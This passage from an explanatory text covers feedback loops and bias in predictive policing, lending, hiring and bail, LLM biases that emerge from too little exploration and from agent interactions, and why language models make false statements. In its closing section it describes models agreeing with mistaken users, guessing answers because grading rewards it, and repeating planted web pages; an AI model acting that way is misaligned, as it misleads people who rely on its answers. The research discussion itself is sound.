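After a month, the first district seems to have nine times as much crime as the second. Every day the software forecasts more incidents there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. Better records at the start would hardly have helped, since counts of 51 and 49 would have become 351 and 49.

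### When patrols follow the records in proportion

Few departments would send every patrol to one place. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a less extreme rule, under which a district with 60 per cent of the recorded incidents has a 60 per cent chance of getting the next patrol. They modelled it as an urn of coloured balls, with a colour for each district and a ball for each recorded incident. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends an officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

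When the districts have equal crime, the shares eventually settle at a value that depends on the starting numbers and on luck. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, the first district's final share will probably be between 50 and 70 per cent, with an average of 60. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The shares have no tendency to return to an even split, because a district that gets more patrols also gets proportionately more new records.

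When one district has more crime than the other, its share of the balls tends to 100 per cent, as Ensign and colleagues proved. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in the first district and an 11 per cent chance in the second. If patrols start out evenly divided, 11 of every 21 new balls at first belong to the second district. Its share grows, so it gets more patrols, which add still more of its balls. But with 100 balls of each colour at the start, it would typically take trillions of new incidents for the second district's share to reach even 90 per cent.

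The takeover is much faster if old records drop out, as they do in PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimated rates of drug crime for two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. Within 1,000 days, nearly all simulated patrols were going to the area with more crime, although it had only 57 per cent of the combined total.

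Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the patrols go. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 57. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that gives each discovered incident less weight the more likely police were to patrol that district. Suppose 90 patrols go to one district and 10 to another, and each patrol finds ten incidents. The raw totals are 900 and 100. If the department discards 90 per cent of the first district's records and 10 per cent of the second's, it keeps 90 from each. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input this way in simulations, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio without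 any change to the program. The correction fails if patrols are better at finding crime in some districts than in others. It also could not have helped in the example where all patrols went to one district, because the other district produced no new records.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had already applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's police records. They compared the city's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

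Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose areas to patrol for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. This disparity came from a skew in the arrest records, without any feedback. To test for feedback, they assumed that targeted patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in an area by 20 per cent, and added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted, with increasing confidence, that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

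One objection is that people may not use or buy drugs near their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation, gave two replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). It said that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which it considers more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the feedback result doesn't require accurate estimates of drug use. The second reply is correct, but the result does require patrols to find extra crime, and the figure of 20 per cent was an assumption. Nobody could check that figure in Oakland because, as Motherboard reported, the city's police turned down predictive policing.

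Evidence from real deployments is thinner than one might expect from the models. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup explained that there had been few independent studies because the companies had not published their raw data. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But skewed predictions alone do not show whether feedback increased the skew.

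The best-known field test is a randomised trial in Los Angeles by Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues. Officers received maps of predicted crime from the algorithm on some days and from human crime analysts on others. The racial and ethnic makeup of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two. This is good evidence that switching to the algorithm did not quickly make arrests more skewed. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because the analysts also relied on police records, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias. The trial also concerned burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, and in the urn model such reports keep the loop weak. Police find drug crime, which Lum and Isaac studied, mainly by looking for it.

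### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the bank's decisions select which cases get a label. Suppose a loan of £1,000 earns the bank £250 if the borrower repays and loses the full £1,000 otherwise. The bank breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay, so it lends to any group whose estimated repayment rate is higher.

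Suppose a bank's model overestimates the share of taxi drivers who will repay a loan, at 85 per cent instead of 70, and underestimates the share of market traders who will, at 60 per cent instead of 85. The bank lends to the taxi drivers, sees more defaults than it expected and corrects its estimate. It refuses the traders, so it never sees evidence that its estimate for them is too low. Overestimates therefore tend to get corrected, while underestimates can last indefinitely. An auditor who checked only the approved loans would miss the mistake about the traders. Ensign and colleagues note a similar gap in predictions of reoffending, which courts can observe only among people they release.

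A decision can also change things other than the training data. In 2023 Nicolò Pagan, Baumann and colleagues divided feedback loops into five kinds according to what the decision affects, and a bank could create all five. Baumann includes the classification in his thesis.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | Refused traders tell other traders not to bother |
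| Individual | The person | A loan lets a trader buy stock and become a safer borrower |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A new loan changes a trader's credit score, though not the trader's reliability |
| Model | The data for the next model | Only approved applicants have repayment records |
| Outcome | The outcome the model predicted | A trader judged risky pays a higher rate and defaults because of it |

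Reweighting the data can help with a model loop, such as the patrol example, but it would not fix an outcome loop, where the prediction actually comes true. The trader's default looks like a correct prediction, and the bank could discover its mistake only by offering similar traders different rates. Not every loop makes bias worse. If loans help traders build stronger businesses, the individual loop could narrow a gap between traders and other borrowers. Social media feeds can also create loops (see "How ranking by engagement affects what people see and believe").

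### Four invented groups

All these examples begin with a gap in the records or a mistaken estimate, but a hiring game shows that a decision-maker can develop a bias from its own early results alone. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske designed the game for people (*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*), and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave it to language models (*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*).

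The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds there is one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The jobs fall into four classes according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors are high in both, lawyers are high only in competence, childcare aides are high only in warmth, and janitors are low in both. The player does not know that every applicant has the same 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

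Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players concentrated each group in particular classes of job. If *p* is the share of a group's hires that fall in a given class, then:

stratification = 2 − the average over groups of [−Σ *p* log₂ *p*]

The sum runs over the four classes. The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one. If every group had ten hires, split 7, 2, 1 and 0 among the classes, the score would be 0.84. Splits of 8 and 2 would give 1.28, and 9 and 1 would give 1.53.

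| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because about ten hires per group will rarely be spread perfectly evenly. People scored well above that, and the seven frontier models of 2025 scored 65 per cent higher than people on average. Newer and larger models usually stratified more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. The same newer models did better on a standard bias test, but that test is made up of single questions, so it can't detect a bias that develops over many decisions.

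The models could have started with these biases if, for example, they associated the name "Tufa" with doctors. Then the same groups should have ended up in the same jobs every time. Instead, the pattern usually varied between runs about as much as it did between people. Claude Sonnet 4's pattern varied less between runs when it answered directly, so it may have started with some slight biases. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, two models stratified them about as strongly, but the pattern varied much less between runs. Those two models seem to have mostly repeated old stereotypes.

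### Why too little exploration creates bias

Someone who makes repeated choices has to balance exploitation (choosing whatever has worked best so far) against exploration (trying something else to learn more about it). Suppose a manager hires one person from each of two groups and from then on always hires from the group with the better success rate. People in both groups succeed 90 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly one of the first two hires fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. If that happens, one group has a recorded success rate of zero. The other group's rate can never fall that low, because it includes one success, so the manager will never hire from the first group again. The manager now believes that this group always fails, even though its true success rate is 90 per cent, the records are accurate and the manager has no dislike of the group.

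People in the game behaved somewhat like this. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, explains that someone who hired a Tufa as a doctor and got bad feedback was unlikely to choose another Tufa for that job. After the game, people rated some groups as more competent or caring than others. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that false stereotypes can arise from choices that are sensible for the individual. The models' choices weren't mistakes under the game's scoring either, since no other choice had a better chance of success. But they would harm a group whose members kept being hired as janitors because one member had been unlucky as a doctor.

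Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which each group was best at one class of job, with success rates ranging from 75 to 90 per cent. They then asked two models which group was best at a job from each class. The models were right 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Playing 80 rounds did not improve the result. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, but the task was also very hard. With 16 combinations of group and job class, even a player who explored them evenly in 40 rounds would have tried each only two or three times, too few to reliably tell 90 per cent from 75 per cent.

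Better reasoning might not cure the problem. According to Tech Brew, one of Wu's co-authors said that language models are largely optimised to generalise from limited data. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploring and exploiting separately and found that reasoning models showed the most promise at exploiting. A model that is good at exploiting but rarely explores will act on a misleading early result more consistently than a careless model would. Wu's results fit this explanation, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

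### What reduced the stratification

Asking the models to reason before answering made only a small difference. Raising the temperature, which makes their choices more random, had a significant effect on only one of the four models for which Wu and colleagues reported results. Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped. Reducing every applicant's chance of success to 10 per cent made the models explore more, because their first choices usually failed, but an employer can't make that change to real applicants.

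Extra information about the candidates reduced stratification more. In a version about placing refugees in cities, giving the models each person's age and education lowered stratification by an average of 0.70. Many models came close to random assignment, but Gemini and Claude still had stratification scores of about 0.7. Hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered stratification by 0.42. Real job applications contain much more than a group label, so models may stratify less in practice than they did in the original game.

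The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, equal to 1 / (1 + the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job). The first Tufa hired for the class of job that includes doctors earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With the bonus, almost all the models stratified less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. The bonus directly rewards an even spread, so this result doesn't show that the models had become better at learning about the applicants. When the groups did differ in what they were good at, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

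### Biases that arise between agents

Testing models one at a time can miss bias that arises when they interact. Neuroscience News' *AI's Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans* describes a 2025 experiment in which groups of language-model agents played a naming game. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but the groups still came to agree on a name. Groups favoured some names over others even when individual agents showed no preference at the start.

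An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose 100 agents choose between A and B and split evenly. They meet in 50 random pairs, about 25 of which disagree. After a disagreement, 40 per cent of the agents that chose A switch to B, while 60 per cent of those that chose B switch to A. About 10 agents leave A and 15 leave B, so A's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. It rises to about 60 per cent in the next round and keeps growing. A test of each agent's first choice would find no bias, because the bias is in how agents respond to disagreement.

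A preference for one arbitrary name over another is harmless, but agents that screen tenants or share notes about job applicants could settle on a harmful convention in the same way. Companies that use groups of agents should therefore test the whole group as well as its members. In the experiment, a small committed minority could also move a whole group to a new convention. A company might use such a minority to correct a harmful convention, but an attacker might use the same method to introduce one.

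### Who pays for exploration

An organisation has to accept some of the people it usually rejects, against its own best estimate, to find out about them. The bank could lend to 100 market traders as a test. If the true repayment rate is 85 per cent, it will gain (85 × £250) − (15 × £1,000), or £6,250, and discover a group of good customers. If its estimate of 60 per cent was right, it will lose £25,000, and 40 traders will have debts they can't repay. A bank that runs no test avoids these risks, but if it is wrong about the traders, they go without loans because of its mistake.

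The bank may test less than its own interests warrant, because the losses come first and rival banks can copy what it learns. It could lower the cost by making smaller loans or by choosing applicants who only just miss the threshold, though the latter would reveal little about people with much lower scores. A regulator that wanted more testing could cover part of the losses, so that neither the bank nor the traders paid for all of them.

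Exploration is less risky in hiring, because a firm can interview someone without offering them a job. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed a screening program that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Using past applications to a large company, they estimated that the program would choose a better and more diverse group of candidates for interview than the company's recruiters had. A conventional program also chose better candidates, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The company had never interviewed some of the applicants the new program would have chosen, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how those applicants would have done. This is promising evidence that a firm can explore without choosing weaker candidates, though it comes from one firm's records.

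In policing, much of the harm from collecting better data would fall on people who have no say in the matter. Random patrols would give a department information about neglected districts, but they could also expose innocent residents to more searches and leave fewer officers where victims need them. In bail decisions, a court could hardly release people it considered dangerous just to improve its data. Researchers can sometimes use differences that already exist, such as those between strict and lenient judges in courts that assign cases at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, which provides evidence of how such defendants behave after release, but there is still no such evidence about defendants whom every judge detains.

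## Whether replacing human deciders reduces bias

Evidence that a program is biased doesn't settle whether an employer or a court should stop using it, because the recruiter or judge who would decide instead may be more biased. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers matched résumés, and those with white-sounding names got substantially more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A recruiter who favors white-sounding names may not know it and can't judge the same résumés afresh with the names swapped, whereas an auditor can run a program thousands of times with only the names changed. If the test shows bias, the developer can change the program, as the makers of the American health program could by replacing cost with a better label.

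This is the best argument for handing decisions to software, but it depends on someone outside the company being able to run the tests and someone inside having a reason to act on the results. It also depends on evidence that the software does better than the people who actually make the decisions.

### Judges and bail

The classic evidence comes from New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared decisions based on its predictions with the judges' decisions.

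Since nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the comparison relied on differences between lenient and strict judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and stricter judges release 80 of every 100 similar defendants. Researchers can use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of those 90 to jail, then compare the other 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. If 12 of the model's 80 missed a court date and 16 of the stricter judges' 80 did, the model's selections were better.

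Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, which, unlike being arrested, does not depend on where the police patrol.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the judges in the study did especially badly with high-risk defendants, and that the stricter ones did not concentrate on jailing the riskiest people. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. It had no information about who would miss court, so its advantage probably came from consistency. A judge may be harsher because of one striking detail in a file, but a model fitted to thousands of decisions averages out such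 reactions.

But the study was a simulation, and no court replaced its judges. The result also depends on what bail decisions are for. If a judge releases a somewhat risky defendant to keep him from losing his job, the release is a mistake by the model's measure, but perhaps not by the judge's. *Man and machine* describes work on the same data in which the results of replacing every human decision depended on assumptions about policy preferences. In practice, judges who receive risk scores frequently override them, so a court that buys the software does not get the simulated gains.

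### Field evidence from hiring

The best recent evidence in favour of software comes from a field experiment with real job applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The tool gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and gave men, white people and Asian people lower ones. In shortlists based on the tool's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates was over 7 points higher.

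A shortlist with more women is not necessarily less biased, since the tool might have overrated them. Avery and colleagues therefore looked up the applicants' employment a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. This makes it unlikely that the tool simply overrated women, though other employers' prejudices also affect who gets a job. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to let the first answer influence their view of the rest, and they gave good and bad candidates similar scores.

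The new technology did put women at a disadvantage, because they were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interviews. These were one-way recordings, in which applicants answer questions on a screen without meeting anyone. Compared with having no interview, this format reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, while a live online interview reduced it by 17. An employer that looked only at the scores would miss the women who had dropped out.

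AI interviewers that hold a conversation may deter fewer applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases, so the experiment did not test replacing human deciders. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, and according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the number who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 18 per cent. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview. That figure measures applicants' perceptions, and the experiment covered only one provider and one kind of job.

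Data from Denmark suggest the opposite. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact. Since 2023, a program has first offered them a list of candidates. The study divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means women were selected at a lower rate. When recruiters ignored the list and searched for themselves, the ratio was 0.81. If they had instead contacted the program's top suggestions, it would have been 0.70.

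The calculation counts every available CV, including those of people unsuited to the job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. The gap between the program and the recruiters is harder to dismiss, because it also appears when both chose candidates for the same vacancies. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the program learned from data from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs. If so, the program still reflects the effects of information that recruiters no longer see. The contrast with the American experiment is a reason to test each product against the recruiters it would replace.

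### Why audits of language models disagree

Many employers now ask a general-purpose language model to compare applicants. Researchers usually test these models the way Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers, by changing a name or another clue to the applicant's identity and leaving the qualifications alone. The results conflict. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites two 2024 audits, one by Armstrong and colleagues that found discrimination against women and one by Wang and colleagues that found the reverse. Most of the ten models tested in the paper itself tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants.

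The audits' results differ partly because they test different models, and even versions of one model can differ sharply. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.1 percentage points less likely to call back a Black applicant than a white one. Afterwards, the gap was 0.2 points. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 favoured women by 3.3 points before post-training and by 9.8 points after it. Some researchers suspect that developers have overcorrected in places while trying to make models behave well, which would explain why older and newer models lean in opposite directions.

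An audit's results also depend on the task. Some audits ask a model to rate one applicant, while others make it choose between two, and models have shown more bias when comparing dialects side by side. Audits also use different clues to an applicant's group. A name can suggest class as well as race, and a graduation date can suggest how recent someone's training is as well as their age. Full résumés give the model more information than a job title and a list of skills.

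Even with the same model and the same résumés, whether an audit finds bias can depend on what the auditor measures. Suppose ten applicants score above 90 and a hundred others are spread evenly between 80 and 81. If changing the name on a résumé in the middle of the hundred lowers its score by 0.2 points, that applicant drops about 20 places, but a shortlist of ten doesn't change. If the tenth and eleventh applicants were nearly tied, the same 0.2 points could lose the tenth an interview. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the study's limits for every variant tested, but a measure of changes in rank gave borderline results.

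A single audit therefore cannot show that language models in general favour women or men. The direction of the bias can change with an update, so an employer that tested last year's version of a model knows little about the current one.

### One model, many employers

For someone looking for work, the variation in bias between employers matters as well as the average. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published the largest study of hiring discrimination from the era of human deciders, after sending about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back, but the gap varied greatly between companies. A Black applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could reasonably hope for better treatment at another.

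Algorithmic monoculture, in which many deciders rely on the same or similar models, could remove that hope. Suppose ten firms each reject 60 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. If all ten use one model with one threshold, the chance is 60 per cent. Each firm's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so auditing any single firm would not reveal the difference.

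Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined this in real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, based only on how they played. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and applicants above 0.5 counted as recommended. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so a human was unlikely to look at applicants who were not recommended.

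The company, pymetrics, tried to remove bias from every model, and its researchers had found no disparities large enough to cause legal concern. They used the four-fifths rule, a guideline for enforcing American employment law, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

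But no one applies to all the positions at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the problem with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With some invented numbers:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
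| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 45 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Both together | 115 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.96 |

The finance job fails the test, although the combined figures pass easily. Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of those with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group in each affected position, about 11,500 more Black and 29,300 more Asian applications would have passed.

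Some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance even if every model were fair. The figure of 10.6 per cent already allows for this, and would be 17.6 per cent without the correction. It may still be too low, because only about 40 per cent of applicants gave their race and the study left out positions where few did. How someone plays a game can evidently act as a proxy for race. The figures can't show whether the models were worse than the people they replaced, because there were no human decisions about the same applicants. They also don't establish that any employer broke the law, because failing the rule is grounds for an investigation and an employer may be able to justify its test.

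*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that overall figures can hide disparities in a partly human process too. It analysed about 497,000 records from a system in which staff search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

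### Rejected everywhere

The pymetrics data also show how often people were rejected from every position they applied to. Of those who applied to exactly four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with a baseline in which decisions are independent. For a person who applied to three positions, the baseline is the chance that three random applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. If the positions reject 30, 40 and 50 per cent of their applicants, that chance is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 per cent.

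The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. On average, pymetrics rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If every position had rejected that share independently, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02 per cent of those who applied to ten. The paper's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, so it differs somewhat from these figures. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent figure for that group represents about 21 people.

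Pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone many times. Some employers shared a model. In most cases the models were different, but they used results from the same games and probably gave similar weight to the same habits of play.

Another possible explanation is that some applicants were weaker. Ten employers that didn't use pymetrics might all reject someone who lacked the skills for the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they could not rule this out. They did check their baseline against Kline's experiment, where it predicted the rate of repeated rejection well. But Kline and his colleagues had designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, which removes the differences in ability that would make real employers agree. The comparison therefore shows that the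 baseline works when applicants are alike, but not how much of the excess in the pymetrics data came from sharing a vendor.

A simulation suggests that rejected applicants could improve their chances by applying for more jobs. Researchers had 495 pymetrics models score 939 people, and every person was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited them to positions connected by shared applicants to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

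Using different vendors might not help much if their products are built alike. Bone and colleagues asked ten language models from ten companies to choose between pairs of invented applicants for 76 occupations, repeating each choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded was 5.6 per cent before the models' post-training and 17.3 per cent after it.

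Because one applicant must lose each comparison, about 1 per cent of applicants would be excluded even if every model had an independent, even chance of preferring either person. If all ten models always agreed, about half would be excluded. Post-training moved the models considerably closer to agreement, and most of this seems to have come from giving more weight to qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants, and after post-training the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for the older group and 14.5 per cent for the younger. An older applicant rejected by one company's model would have had little reason to expect a better result from another's.

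### Whether human review is a safeguard

Companies often answer such worries by promising that a person makes the final decision. That helps only if the person notices the model's mistakes, and several experiments suggest that people tend to adopt them instead. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy overall. The answers leaned slightly towards "sad", and an AI trained on them leaned further. New participants who saw the AI's judgements became more likely to answer "sad", even when they answered before seeing its judgement. In a University of Washington study, people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, most people's choices did too, whichever race it was.

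A reviewer can also add bias to a score that has none. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Seeing the estimate reduced the probability of a jail sentence for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. This reversed the gap, from about 14 percentage points against affluent defendants to about 17 against poorer ones. An audit of the risk model alone could not have found this, because the difference arose in how the judges used the estimate.

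Experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on AI. Kaya and Bogers cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's work on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when a high-quality AI helped them. People seem more likely to stop checking an assistant's work when the assistant is good.

Yet human review reduced bias at Jobindex. When recruiters looked at the program's list and then searched for more candidates themselves, the parity ratio among the people they contacted was 0.85, better than the program's 0.70 and the 0.81 of recruiters who skipped the list. The ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they chose from the list and 0.88 among those they found in their own searches afterwards. Recruiters decided which vacancies to use the list for, so those jobs may have differed from the others. This makes the advantage over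 unaided recruiters less certain than the advantage over the program.

The setting probably explains much of the contrast with the experiments. Jobindex hides names, photographs and sex from its recruiters but lets them search the whole database. Someone who sees only a program's shortlist can't restore anyone the program left out. At a company that used pymetrics to discard 1,000 applications, a manager who carefully read the remaining 1,400 could not have helped the people already rejected. A firm that wants review to correct a model therefore needs its staff to read a sample of the rejected applications, preferably forming a view before they see the score.

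### Current law

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring by software as well as by people. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of the legal theory behind adverse-impact claims, but Bommasani and colleagues say the order's effect on employment policy is still unclear. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The city's example of how to calculate the ratios appears to pool a vendor's data across employers, the method under which pymetrics passed. Galdón-Clavell cites a study in which only 5 per cent of covered employers had posted an audit. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, which will require risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. European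 employers must already obey equality law, which prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination but sets no numerical threshold like four-fifths.

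## How language models produce and repeat false claims

A recruiter can check a program's score against the application, but someone who asks a chatbot how to register to vote may have nothing to compare the answer with, and could miss the deadline if it is wrong. Language models make false statements for at least four reasons. They guess when they lack information, repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text, agree with mistaken users (which researchers call sycophancy), and pass on errors from web pages. These faults need different remedies, and a tester can often tell them apart.

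| Cause | What a test would show |
|---|---|
| Guessing | Asked repeatedly, the model gives different wrong answers, mostly about obscure facts |
| Imitation | It gives the same wrong answer each time, and many people make the same mistake |
| Sycophancy | Its answer changes when the user states a different opinion |
| Poor or planted web pages | The error disappears when the tester turns off web search or removes the page |

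In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about claims it was about to debunk, and some of the errors in their answers were probably guesses. Grok correctly answered that Keir Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had never made. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this error but wrongly answered that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. The change suggests guessing, since a model that relied on one false page or a popular belief would be more likely to repeat the same error. ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name and the date on which an Israeli news outlet had supposedly posted it.

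### Guessing and how tests reward it

When a language model makes a plausible but false statement, researchers call it a hallucination. Lawyers were once fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited court cases a model had invented. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this incident and shows that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate sometimes, even under ideal conditions.

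Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays it mentions only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the training text never mentions. If a model imitates such text faithfully, about a fifth of its birthday statements will also be about such people. It has no way to work out their birthdays, so nearly all of these statements will be false, even if everything in the training text was true.

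That describes a model straight after pre-training, and post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because developers grade them as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

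The threshold rule for the pollutant applies here too, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a lost point as the miss. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worthwhile when:

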